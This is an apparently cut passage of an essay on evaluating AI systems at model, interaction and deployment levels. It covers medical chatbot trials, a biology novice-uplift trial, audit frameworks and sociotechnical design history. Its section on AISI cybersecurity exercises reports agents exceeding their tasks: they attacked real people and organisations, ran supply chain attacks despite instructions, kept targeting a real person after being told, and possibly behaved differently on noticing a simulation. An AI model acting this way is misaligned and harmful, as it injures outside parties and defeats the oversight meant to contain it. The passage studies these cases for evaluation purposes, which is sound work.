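The nurse might not fix the problem. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and another in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one. In both studies the AI alone outperformed the people it was assisting.

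A failure in use may be fixable by changing the model. A doctor who hears about heartburn asks about other symptoms, because patients may not know which ones are important. Bean and colleagues say that a chatbot for patients will need similar skills. If developers could train a model to ask such questions, changing the model would correct a problem that only a test with people had revealed.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

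Tests of models alone have also raised concern about biological weapons. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a report on trends in AI. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the institute found that some systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of biology and chemistry knowledge and were making higher-level laboratory expertise accessible to laypeople.

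A few months earlier, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had tested 153 laypeople, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, each participant worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, attempting five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models, chosen for their scores on biology tests, ran without their safety filters. Assessors judged each task without knowing which group the participant was in.

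Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people (6.6%) with the internet alone. With so few successes, the results are compatible with language models cutting the completion rate by three quarters, but also with them more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues looked for smaller effects in several ways. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded against 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more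 likely than none, but the data do not rule out a small disadvantage or a chance of success two and a half times as high.

The contrast with the model-only tests again supports the insufficiency reading, since a buyer or regulator could not have predicted a 5.2% completion rate from a score above expert level. But part of the gap came from the models. In one task they frequently recommended the wrong materials, and participants who asked for supplies sooner were no more likely to ask for the right ones. A model-level test of this kind of advice could have revealed the weakness without a laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which suggests that written advice was also a poor way to learn manual skills.

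Despite this null result with mid-2025 models, 2026 models might help novices. They might recommend the right materials, or give better guidance from photographs, which 60% of the language-model group uploaded. The trial tested only one deployment, so the result doesn't cover trained biologists or novices with a teacher. Participants could also switch freely between models, so the trial can't show how much the choice of model mattered. The variation reading remains untested for this harm.

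The chatbots in the medical study did less good than their test scores implied, and the models in the biology trial posed less danger than theirs did, at least when used by that trial's participants. A company that wanted to relax its safeguards could therefore cite system-level evidence, but to do so honestly it would need a new trial for each generation of models.

### The same set-up with a different model

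AISI has published the clearest results in which the outcome depended on the model. They concern AI agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps without waiting for instructions. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 cybersecurity exercise in which seven models attempted challenges on simulated networks, in a total of 122 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous activity. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the test and took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

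| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The share of runs is a fairer measure than the number of actions, because most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent. The shares also need caution, because some agents found and used accounts and files that earlier agents had left online, so one run could influence the next. In some runs, AISI had also set up the instructions wrongly, and the agent came to believe it could not solve the challenge without going outside the intended task. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, although some agents broke them even with the correct instructions. If Mythos 5 received more of the faulty runs than the other models, part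 of its higher rate would be due to the set-up.

AISI then measured how often agents completed a supply chain attack in a simulation that could not reach real targets. In such an attack, an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed the attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). All three are OpenAI models, and the company's filters were off. AISI's main reservation was that the models may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. If Astra noticed more often than Sol, the gap between their rates might not carry over to real networks.

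Anthropic made a narrower comparison by having different models continue from one point in the record of the July incident. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, against 0% to 13% for three other models, as Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026). Giving every model the same situation is a strength of the design, but Mythos 5's own earlier actions had led to that situation. The 83% is therefore the chance that Mythos 5 takes the next step after a run has already gone that far, and the other models might rarely reach that point by themselves.

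The models differ even more in capability, meaning what a model can do when it tries. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt to break into AISI's hardest simulated company network, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Mathur adds in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error started the two Astra models further inside the network than AISI had intended. If Sol did not have the same advantage, the comparison exaggerates the difference between the models.

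These results rule out the idea that the model hardly matters once an organisation has chosen its set-up. A company that replaced GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra in AISI's simulation and changed nothing else would have gone from no attacks to an attack in nearly three runs out of ten. But the results cannot refute the variation reading, because the experiment used only one set-up and so cannot show how much set-ups matter.

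### What happens when the set-up changes too

AISI changed parts of the set-up in some tests, with mixed results. In the September simulation, its rewritten instructions explicitly limited agents to a list of local components. After that, GPT-6 Astra still completed attacks on simulated internet targets, but only occasionally.

In a follow-up to the July incident, AISI also gave Mythos 5 a summary of its own actions so far and repeatedly edited it to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attack did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). Telling this model the facts would therefore not have protected an organisation that relied on doing so.

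Cutting off internet access would have protected everyone outside AISI, whichever model was running. AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled the July incident. It had granted internet access so that agents could download tools, and it had no monitoring designed to stop an agent during a run. In the most serious case, the maintainer of the targeted software recognised the malicious code and rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

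The answer therefore depends on the outcome under study. The July figures for attempted attacks differ greatly from one model to another, but the figure for harm to anyone outside the test is zero for all seven models, and AISI gives human vigilance much of the credit. A supporter of the variation reading who names the harm as "attacks by AI agents" has to specify which outcome she means, because the evidence for one doesn't apply to the other.

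There is also evidence that the ranking of two models can reverse from one test to another. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had simulated ordinary coding work and flagged misaligned behaviour by severity. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra's rate was about half of Sol's in OpenAI's simulation but more than four times Sol's in AISI's.

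This looks like the reversed ranking in the invented table. A company relying on OpenAI's evidence might have been right to choose Astra for routine programming but wrong to choose it for security testing. But the two simulations differ in more than the setting. OpenAI counted flags of several kinds while AISI counted completed attacks, and OpenAI was assessing its own product. Even within OpenAI's simulation, Astra drew more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials, so some of the reversal may come from what each team chose to count.

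This supports the insufficiency reading even if the reversal is only partly real. Each simulation is a reasonable test of how a model behaves without supervision, yet a buyer who had seen only one would have expected the wrong result from the other.

### Crossing models with deployments

Researchers can measure how much the model and the deployment each contribute by testing every model in every deployment. *Propensity Inference*, by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, did something similar for agents. It varied 12 features of the environment, such as how the goal was worded and whether the goal conflicted with other instructions, and estimated how much each changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour across many models. Instructions and conflicts between goals had some of the largest effects.

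This approach also helps with a common criticism of such tests, that researchers find alarming behaviour because they look for it. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges this criticism. A single alarming case gives little idea of how common the behaviour is. Measuring how the rate changes with the environment is more informative, although an environment made of instructions and files still leaves out the staff who might step in.

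For the insurer, a decisive trial could test four models in each of four deployments: the chatbot alone, with a fixed list of questions about symptoms, with a nurse who reads the conversations, and with a nurse who also phones members back. The trial would randomly assign participants to these 16 combinations, or cells, and a further group would use no chatbot. Doctors who did not know each participant's cell would judge whether the participant had chosen the right level of care.

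The size of the trial depends on how common the outcome is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, *p* and *q*, at the usual 5% threshold, each cell needs about

7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

answers. Around 43% of the answers in Bean and colleagues' experiment gave the right course of action. Detecting a rise from 43% to 53% would take about 390 answers per cell, or some 6,200 across the 16 cells, compared with the 2,400 that they collected. To find out whether the gap between two models changes by ten percentage points from one deployment to another, the insurer would need about twice as many. That check is worth paying for, since it would reveal a reversed ranking.

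Actual harm is much harder to measure because it is rare. Distinguishing a cell with 20 harmed members per 10,000 sessions from one with 40 would take nearly 12,000 sessions per cell, or about 190,000 in total. A large insurer could collect that many over time, but it would have to expose real members to the deployments it expected to be worse. It would be sensible to run the scenarios first, drop the worst combinations and count real harm only among the rest.

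As with Wind and colleagues' six conditions, the result would depend on what the insurer chose to test, so the insurer should include only models it could buy and staffing it could pay for.

Until someone runs trials like this, the insufficiency reading is well supported for medical advice to the public, at least with the 2024 models that Bean and colleagues tested. It has fair support for novices in a laboratory and for agents that exceed their instructions. Nobody has established the variation reading for any of the three. The variation reading is least convincing for attempted attacks by agents, where changing the model within one set-up moved the rate from zero to 29.2%. The available deployments would have to differ by more than that to account for most of the variation, and AISI's rewritten instructions are the only hint so far that they might.

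## Choosing the level at which to evaluate

The insurer cannot run a 16-cell trial for every question about its chatbot, and many questions don't need one. Evaluators can test in an afternoon whether the model identifies an ache in the left arm as a possible sign of a heart attack. They need a study with people to find out whether members will mention the ache, and months of records to find out whether the chatbot delays members' treatment. In layered evaluation, evaluators test the model, people's use of it and its wider effects, and report the results for each separately.

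### One risk at three layers

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) divides safety evaluation into three layers. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, including the training data and any filters. The human interaction layer covers the people who use the system or see its output. The systemic impact layer covers institutions, the economy and the natural environment.

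At every layer, the evaluator names a harm, picks something observable to stand in for it, measures that, and judges whether the result is acceptable. Evaluators can go wrong in many ways when they pick the stand-in. For example, one set of tests for harmful stereotyping measured how strongly a model associated certain pairs of words, including "Norwegian" and "salmon", an association that seems harmless.

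Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as an example. At the capability layer, the evaluator measures how often the system produces falsehoods. The benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats false answers it learned from human writing. Other evaluators compare a model's statements with Wikipedia, or pay annotators to look for a source that supports each one. The developer is mainly responsible for this work because it knows the system best, though outside auditors can repeat it.

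A good score justifies the claim that the system rarely states falsehoods in response to prompts like those in the test, but not the claim that few people will be misled. A realistic video of a cat scuba diving is false but unlikely to fool anyone, while a genuine photograph labeled with the wrong event can fool many.

At the human interaction layer, the evaluator shows content to participants and measures whether they can spot the falsehoods or whether their beliefs change. In several of the experiments that Weidinger and colleagues review, AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than human-written misinformation did. The company that builds the product is usually best placed to run such studies. The results support claims about people like the participants who use a similar product for a similar length of time.

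Evaluating at this layer can reveal harms that no test of the model would find. Some research suggests that when a platform labels some items as fake, readers become more inclined to believe the unlabeled ones. Labeling the model's output could therefore make people more gullible about content the model didn't produce.

At the systemic layer, the evaluator might track public trust in the news, or the share of public information that is synthetic and misleading. One group of researchers compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with different levels of access to a generative AI system. Governments, civic groups and other third parties are often best placed to do this work. The evaluator can use such figures to show that something changed after release, but needs a good comparison to show that the AI system caused it.

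Weidinger and colleagues say that evaluators can work on all three layers at once, and that some work at each layer can begin before the system is finished. For example, a newspaper could test its labels on readers before choosing a model.

Weidinger and colleagues collected every evaluation that they and their reviewers knew had been applied to a generative AI system as of 10 October 2023. Most were at the capability layer, and few covered human interaction or systemic impact. About three quarters of all the evaluations covered text output, four evaluations covered audio, and none covered video. The collection may have missed evaluations that this group didn't know about, and it predates the medical and biology trials, so the balance may have improved since then.

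### Three audits of three parties

A regulator also has to know whose records to inspect. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes governance audits of the company that develops a language model, model audits before the model's release, and application audits of products built on it.

Governance auditors examine the developer's procedures, its records of how it built the model, and how it assigns responsibilities. They need access to staff, documents and training data, and they report mainly to the developer's management. Model auditors test how well the model performs, how it handles unexpected inputs, how easily someone could extract private training data from it, and how truthful its outputs are. They need access to the model and its training data but not to the developer's internal processes. Application auditors check whether a product's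 purpose is legal and fits the uses the developer intended, then assess its effects before and after launch. They often need only the product's inputs and outputs.

The two schemes overlap only partly. An application audit of the insurer's chatbot might include a study of members' conversations and a count of late hospital admissions, which belong to different layers in Weidinger and colleagues' scheme. A governance audit fits none of those layers, because it examines an organisation without measuring the AI system or its effects. An evaluator can use the layers to choose a method and the audit types to work out whose cooperation she needs.

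Mökander and colleagues also want each audit to inform the others. If a model audit recorded that the model rarely asks about missing symptoms, the application auditor would know to look for that problem at the insurer. If she found it, the developer could use her report to improve the next version.

However, their scheme has no governance audits for companies that, like the insurer, build products on someone else's model. Mökander and colleagues considered such audits but decided they would be hard to carry out because there are so many of these companies. In the heartburn case, the insurer decides whether nurses read the conversations and whether managers benefit when members stay away from hospital. An application auditor could measure the resulting harm without learning about those decisions, so the claim that the three audits are together enough to identify the risks of language models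 is too strong. Auditing a health insurer's management would be reasonable, even though auditing the management of every small app developer would be excessive.

### Matching a claim to its evidence

Evaluators can collect good evidence at one level and still draw their conclusion at another. To prevent this, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, proposed that anyone who claims a system is aligned (roughly, that it does what people want from it) should state the level of the evidence. They distinguish four:

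- Model-level evidence concerns what training has built into the model.
- Response-level evidence concerns its outputs when the inputs are fixed.
- Interaction-level evidence concerns how it behaves over the course of a conversation.
- Deployment-level evidence concerns the whole system at work in an organisation, with its policies and oversight.

The argument for separating the levels of evaluation uses the formula B = *f*(M, S, C), where B is the behaviour of the deployed system, M is the model, S is the scaffold (the instructions, memory, search, interface and tools around the model) and C is the context (the users, the task and the oversight). Suppose two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies first. The two systems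 behave differently even though they share a model, so a test of M alone cannot predict what either will do.

The logic is sound, but it proves only that S and C can affect behaviour, not that they affect it enough to change anyone's decision. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore carried out two studies.

In the first study, two trained coders who were not among the authors scored 11 benchmarks from 0 to 2 on each of eight features of interaction, such as whether the benchmark rewards a model for clarifying a vague request. They later added five more benchmarks. The coders' agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

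None of the 16 benchmarks measured whether a model helps users verify its output, for instance by stating its uncertainty or citing a source. Only one gave even partial credit for letting users control how the model reaches an answer. Of the 128 scores, 93 were zeros and only 10 were 2s. Four benchmarks designed around interaction received nine of the ten 2s, mostly for different features.

A benchmark can use real conversations and still evaluate only individual responses. WildBench draws on more than a million chat logs but scores a single response to each task. Similarly, an insurer that collects real messages from members and grades the chatbot's next reply is still gathering response-level evidence.

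This count is more recent than the DeepMind count but narrower, because it covers benchmarks and leaves out experiments with people. The coding rules also favoured the conclusion. Borderline cases generally received the lower score, which Vishwarupe and colleagues call conservative, but low scores support the main finding when that finding is an absence. One coder gave the HELM benchmark partial credit for helping users verify output, but the final score was zero. Counting it would have changed "none of 16" to "one of 16", which is not much of a difference. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that their list of features comes from one research tradition and that a different tradition would have produced a different audit.

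In the second study, they gave 15 medical, legal and technical prompts to three models, each with four different sets of standing instructions. This produced 180 transcripts. Twelve of the prompts left out information that a good answer would need. Coders who did not know which instructions the model had received scored how well each transcript helped the user to check the answer, again from 0 to 2. These are the average scores for the 12 incomplete prompts:

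| | No special instructions | Clarify first | Propose a plan and wait | Help the user verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

When instructed to help the user verify, Claude reached the top score on all 12 prompts, but GPT-4o's average didn't change. Llama did best with no special instructions, although the differences between its scores could be due to chance.

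By the same calculation used for the invented figures for models A and B, the model accounts for 18% of the variation between these 12 averages, the instructions for 19%, and the particular pairing of the two for 63%. Chance inflates the last figure, since each average is based on only 12 prompts. Even so, a company that picked its model from one test and its instructions from another could easily end up with a pair that did not work together.

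Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that the gap in existing benchmarks can't be closed at the model level. They are right about measurement, but changing the model can still help. A company that had instructed GPT-4o to help users verify could have raised the score from 0.33 to 2.00 just by switching to Claude.

No human users took part, so the transcripts cannot show whether anyone would have checked an answer. Claude also offered help with verification when the prompt was already complete, and the scoring did not separate useful help from clutter. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this interaction-level evidence. Weidinger and colleagues say that evaluating human interaction always requires human participants, so they would presumably call the test a capability test. The insurer can avoid arguing over the label by reporting what the test varied and who took part.

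In a six-item reporting template, the person making the claim states its level, the model-level evidence, the interactional evidence, the scaffold, the context, and which combinations of model, scaffold and context (M, S and C) the evidence covers. "Not measured" is an acceptable answer. The insurer's summary might then read: "When instructed to ask about other symptoms, model B led 53% of adult volunteers to the right level of care in written scenarios. Effects on real members were not measured."

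Vishwarupe and colleagues add a rule that the insurer should not adopt, which is that evidence at one level is minimally sufficient for claims at that level and sets an upper limit for claims at higher levels. The medical trial fits this rule, because people using the chatbots did worse than the chatbots alone. But a deployment can also be safer than its model. AISI's July exercise did no known harm to outsiders, partly because a software maintainer spotted the malicious code. A nurse who catches the chatbot's mistakes would also make a deployment safer than its model.

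### Which questions need which evidence

The insurer should first identify the decision it has to make and the result that would change that decision. It can then ask whether a capability test would be enough to decide. Such a test is often enough to reject a model, as an insurer could have done in the medical trial after seeing how the models handled complete cases.

Approving a model on a capability test alone is safe only if the model cannot contribute to the harm in any of the planned uses. This might be true of a model that can only sort messages by language. For a model that gives advice, the insurer should ask whether the harm depends on what people say, believe or do. If it does, the evaluation needs human participants.

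If the harm is too rare, too slow or too dependent on scale to appear in a study, the insurer has to monitor the chatbot after release.

| Question about the chatbot | Evidence needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model recognise a heart attack in a complete written case? | Capability test | Only the model and the text matter |
| Does a new version give worse answers to the same 1,000 messages? | Capability test | The inputs are identical |
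| Do members mention the important symptoms? | Human participants | Simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones |
| Do members understand when to call an ambulance? | Human participants | The wording may be clear to doctors but not to patients |
| Do nurses read less carefully after six months? | Monitoring | The effect takes time to develop |
| Do more members with emergencies reach hospital late? | Monitoring with a comparison group | The harm is rare and has other causes |
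| Who can switch the chatbot off at night? | Governance audit | The answer is in the insurer's procedures |

Companies already monitor clicks, return visits and completed tasks in deployed systems. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that these figures measure whether a product meets the company's goals, not whether it helps the user. They therefore disagree with people who say this data makes further evaluation unnecessary. The man with heartburn would look like a satisfied member in the insurer's usage data, because he got a quick answer, stopped typing and went to bed.

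Developers of general-purpose models face a harder choice, since they don't know who will use the model or for what. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that these developers imagine specific uses, beginning with the riskiest, and trace the steps a user would take in each. A developer could test medical advice to the public this way and publish the results. The insurer would still need its own study, but it could use those results to decide what to examine first.

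### When the model changes before the results arrive

Critics can accept all of this and still object that studies above the capability layer take too long. Bean and colleagues gathered their medical data in 2024 and published in 2026. AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and reported on its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in September. By the time a careful study is published, hardly anyone may still use the model it tested.

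The size of the problem depends on how long the study takes and how long the model stays in use. Suppose the insurer replaces its model every ten weeks and starts a six-week study on the day of each launch. It can use the results for only the last four weeks of that model's use. A twelve-week study would end after the insurer had already replaced the model. If the insurer finishes the six-week study before launch, it can use the results for all ten weeks, but members have to wait six weeks longer for a model that might be better.

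Weidinger and colleagues call this difficulty Collingridge's dilemma. The earlier people evaluate a technology, the more they can change it but the less they know about its effects. The dilemma is less severe for software because developers can update it after release. But updates can also undermine an evaluation, because a developer may change a model without announcing it, leaving the insurer running a model it never tested.

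The insurer can ask its supplier for a fixed version of the model and keep using it until a study of the replacement is finished. This works for a medical chatbot, where a few months' delay is unlikely to ruin the business. It works less well for a security team whose attackers already use the newer models, or for a customer whose supplier withdraws the old version.

Some findings also remain useful after the model is replaced. The medical trial's success rates for GPT-4o are out of date, but its finding that people leave out symptoms is mostly about people. A newer chatbot might elicit those symptoms with better questions, but its designers would still have to plan for patients who don't volunteer them.

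Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend fixed scaffolds, meaning that evaluators test each new model with the same instructions and interface, so that any difference in the results comes from the model. This makes results from different laboratories comparable, which answers the objection that every deployment is unique. It also saves the time needed to design a new study for each model.

Replacing people with scripted prompts, as in the 180 transcripts, saves the most but gives weaker evidence. Comparing models this way can also mislead, because Claude would look far better than GPT-4o under the instructions to help users verify, while other instructions might suit GPT-4o better. A buyer should therefore test each model under the common scaffold and again under the instructions it would use.

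The insurer can also use capability tests as early warnings that a slower study is needed. It could save 200 opening messages in which members left out an important symptom, then count how often each new version asks about it. If the rate fell by more than ten percentage points, a drop unlikely to occur by chance, the insurer would postpone the switch and test the new version with people. Developers can look for warning signs even earlier, in the training data or in a small trial version of the model.

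An early warning test is only useful if it predicts what happens with people. In the medical trial, exam scores and simulated patients failed to do this. The insurer should compare its test results with those of each human study and replace the test if it misses a failure that the study finds. Until the test has a good record, the insurer can use it to delay a version but not to approve one.

Engineers could also spoil the test by training the model on the 200 messages. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Weidinger and colleagues recommend separating the people who build a system from those who test its safety, and keeping the tests secret from the builders.

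These replies work for the insurer but much less well for a developer that wants to know how its next model will affect public trust in the news. Weidinger and colleagues concede that evidence gathered after release comes too late to guide development or prevent the first harms. That evidence can inform regulation and later models, but before launch a developer can only forecast such effects, even if it promises to measure them.

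### Results with too many possible causes

Suppose late hospital admissions fall in the three months after nurses begin reading the conversations. Their reading may have caused the drop, or the members who used the chatbot in those months may have been healthier. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring alone rarely isolates a cause.

The insurer can largely solve this by randomising the order in which its offices receive the nurses. The offices still waiting become the comparison group, and every office eventually gets nurses. But the pilot exposes members to a chatbot that the insurer has not yet shown to be safe, so the pilot should come after the study with volunteers.

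Small pilots can also mislead. Nurses who phone everyone back when the chatbot has 50 users a day may stop when it has 500. The insurer would need to repeat the measurement as the service grows.

Researchers cannot randomly assign whole societies to have or not have an AI system. They can sometimes use an accident of history, such as a policy that gives one region access before another. These opportunities are rare, and using them requires strong assumptions about how the policy affected use of the system. Critics are right that systemic evaluation will seldom show what a single model did to something as broad as public trust. Approving or rejecting a model based on such data would be a mistake, but the same data might still help a government decide whether AI products in general should carry labels.

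### Who has to do the work

Weidinger and colleagues assign the main responsibility for evaluating capabilities to developers, human interaction to companies that build products, and systemic impact to governments and other third parties. They add that all of these parties share some responsibility at every layer.

The first two assignments are clear enough to use. A company that both develops the model and sells the product has to do both jobs. The third is weaker, because an organisation can be "best positioned" to study an effect without having a duty or a budget to study it. If the health regulator, a patients' group and a university are all well placed to count late admissions, each can reasonably assume that another is doing so.

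The audit scheme has a similar weakness. Mökander and colleagues say that who should conduct the audits is outside the scope of their work. They leave it to the developer to act on the governance auditor's recommendations, and they accept that the scheme depends on people at each level wanting good governance or having an incentive to provide it.

The objection that nobody is clearly responsible is correct about systemic impact as the frameworks describe it, but the insurer and its regulator could assign responsibility for a single product. For each question in the table, they could name who will collect the evidence, when it is due, and what decision a bad result will trigger. For example, the chief medical officer might report late admissions every quarter and suspend the chatbot if they exceed the agreed limit.

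The regulator would also need the power to see the conversation logs, which the insurer holds. Without them, an outside evaluator could count the late admissions but not tell which members had asked the chatbot for advice first.

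## Why earlier sociotechnical design methods gave engineers little to work with

Suppose the insurer learns from its study that half the volunteers never mention the ache in the arm. The engineers now know that something is wrong, but critics complain that the sociotechnical view doesn't help engineers decide what to build instead. Sociotechnical researchers had made much the same complaint about their own design methods years before AI safety researchers took up the idea.

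### Mumford's ETHICS method

By the 1980s, the tradition that began in British coal mines had produced methods for introducing computers into workplaces. One of the best known was ETHICS, short for Effective Technical and Human Implementation of Computer-based Systems, which Enid Mumford developed at Manchester Business School. Baxter, in *Socio-technical Systems*, describes it as a series of six steps. The insurer might follow them like this:

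1. Diagnose the economic and social needs. The phone line costs too much, and the nurses who answer it are tired of reading from a script.
2. Set objectives for efficiency and for job satisfaction. Members should get an answer within five minutes, and nurses should spend most of their time on work that uses their training.
3. Develop several strategies that meet both sets of objectives and choose the best. In one strategy, the chatbot answers routine questions and nurses take the rest. In another, it only collects symptoms, and a nurse answers everyone.
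4. Design the chosen strategy in detail.
5. Put the design into practice.
6. Evaluate the system once it has bedded in.

Designers identify technical options and ways of organising staff at the same time, because each usually depends on the other. For example, a chatbot that only collects symptoms is useless without enough nurses to respond, and paying nurses to read conversations achieves little if the software doesn't let them step in.

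This is much closer to a set of instructions than John Law's advice to handle heterogeneity in all its complexity. But the third step settles the choice only if one strategy is better on both counts. If the first strategy saves more money and the second gives nurses better jobs, the insurer still has to decide how much money the better jobs are worth.

The two kinds of objective, efficiency and job satisfaction, also leave out the safety of the man with heartburn. Mumford's method does take account of the views of everyone with a stake in the system, so the insurer could add members' safety as a third objective, but somebody would have to think of it.

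### Why managers set such methods aside

Baxter writes that two management movements largely displaced sociotechnical methods in the late 1980s. Lean production aimed to remove every activity that did not add value for the customer. Business process re-engineering meant redesigning a company's work from scratch, usually around new computer systems. Sociotechnical methods hardly changed while companies reorganised, and people came to see the methods as unable to cope with the changes. The methods also reflected where they came from. Scandinavian versions, for example, grew out of a culture of workplace democracy that a company elsewhere might not share.

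The loss of popularity does not show that the methods failed, since re-engineering itself had mixed results. But their supporters would have had trouble showing that they worked. In 2011, Baxter and the software engineer Ian Sommerville published a paper on why so few developers used them. Its abstract, reproduced in the University of St Andrews' *Socio-technical Systems* reading list, says it is widely acknowledged that a sociotechnical approach makes systems more acceptable to users and delivers better value. Yet one problem Baxter identifies is the lack of agreed criteria for success, partly because measures for the social side of a system are hard to find. Without such criteria, people can't check whether a method delivers better value.

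### Baxter's eight problems

The problem closest to the engineers' complaint is that the methods helped people analyse a system that had already been built, but offered little support for building a good one. The study of Sepsis Watch has the same limitation. Elish and Watkins discovered how much the program depended on nurses by examining it when it was already in use. A designer at another hospital would learn from the study to think about the nurses, but not what to build for them.

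Earlier sociotechnical design methods lacked success criteria, which engineers need. Designers also had trouble deciding where to draw the system's boundary and how much detail to include, and they tended to describe the technical parts more fully. The insurer's team, for example, might draw forty software components and one box labelled "nurses". The methods also gave little help in finding the right users and other stakeholders. The insurer has a list of its nurses, but not of the relatives who type questions for elderly members or the ambulance crews who will get more calls if the chatbot is too cautious.

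The other four problems concern the people and ideas behind the methods:

- Researchers used terms inconsistently and did not even agree on what a sociotechnical system was.
- Some people thought the humanistic values behind the methods were incompatible with managers' values.
- Some disciplines did not understand what others could contribute.
- The methods looked out of date because they had not kept up with changes in organisations.

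A better method could fix most of the eight problems, but probably not the conflict over values. Having a nurse phone members back may make the nurse's job more satisfying but also cost the insurer more, whatever method it uses. A method can at most make the conflict visible early enough for someone to settle it.

### The remedy and what it requires

Baxter and Sommerville proposed sociotechnical systems engineering, a set of methods that support the technical work of systems engineering, according to the introduction to the University of St Andrews' *Socio Technical Systems Engineering Handbook*. A team can therefore keep its usual process and add these methods to it. They divide the additional work into "sensitisation and awareness", which makes people on a project aware of one another's concerns, and "constructive engagement", which brings those concerns into decisions about the system.

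In practice, a project needs someone to watch people work. Sommerville's *Requirements and Design* recommends short observational studies as a normal part of deciding what a system must do. Teams can combine these studies with prototypes, or use them to check whether requirements they have already written make sense. The approach grew out of research at Lancaster University in the early 1990s, when software engineers and sociologists studied air traffic controllers at work.

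The project also needs regular contact between the people changing the organisation and the people building the software. Baxter points out that the first group usually knows the business and the second the technology. Without that contact, the insurer's operations manager might cut the night shift in the same month the engineers add a button for reaching a nurse.

An engineer with six weeks could do some of this. She might spend two days beside the nurses on the phone line and notice that when a caller mentions heartburn, they ask about pain in the arm or jaw before suggesting anything. She could then require the chatbot to ask the same questions before it recommends a treatment, and try a prototype on volunteers. So the remedy does help with synthesis, at least where a skilled person already does the job well and the engineer can watch.

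It helps less when the system has no human predecessor, or when its users have little to do with one another. Alter (2019) argues that joint optimisation, the traditional aim of designing the social and technical parts to work best together, is unsuitable in many situations. The social part may be hard to define as a system, and in a new venture it may still be changing. A researcher could observe the miners working in teams, but the insurer's members are strangers to one another who type alone at home, so two days with the nurses would reveal little about what the members leave out.

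Alter also says that the sociotechnical approach needs to stop depending on experienced consultants or academic researchers. The introduction to the University of St Andrews handbook partly explains this dependence by describing sociotechnical systems engineering as reliant on judgement and creativity, like all systems engineering, and not reducible to a standard set of processes. That is fair, but other engineers have standard tests and safety margins to support their judgement. Baxter and Sommerville left it to future research to work out how to apply their approach cost-effectively, so the insurer would have to guess whether two days of observation were enough.

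### The same problems in current AI guidance

Baxter's list can also be used to check recent guidance. In *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions*, a two-page sheet for policymakers, Chen and Metcalf ask what systems surround a technology, what problem it can actually solve, and what inequalities of power are involved. They give three recommendations under each question.

Some of these are specific. Chen and Metcalf would stop the use of AI wherever nobody has shown that it works in the real world, and would require that people can appeal to a human when an algorithmic system fails. The insurer could meet the appeal requirement by giving every member a way to reach a nurse. The effectiveness requirement puts the burden of proof on the insurer, which is a step towards a success criterion, but it doesn't specify how much effectiveness is enough or compared with what.

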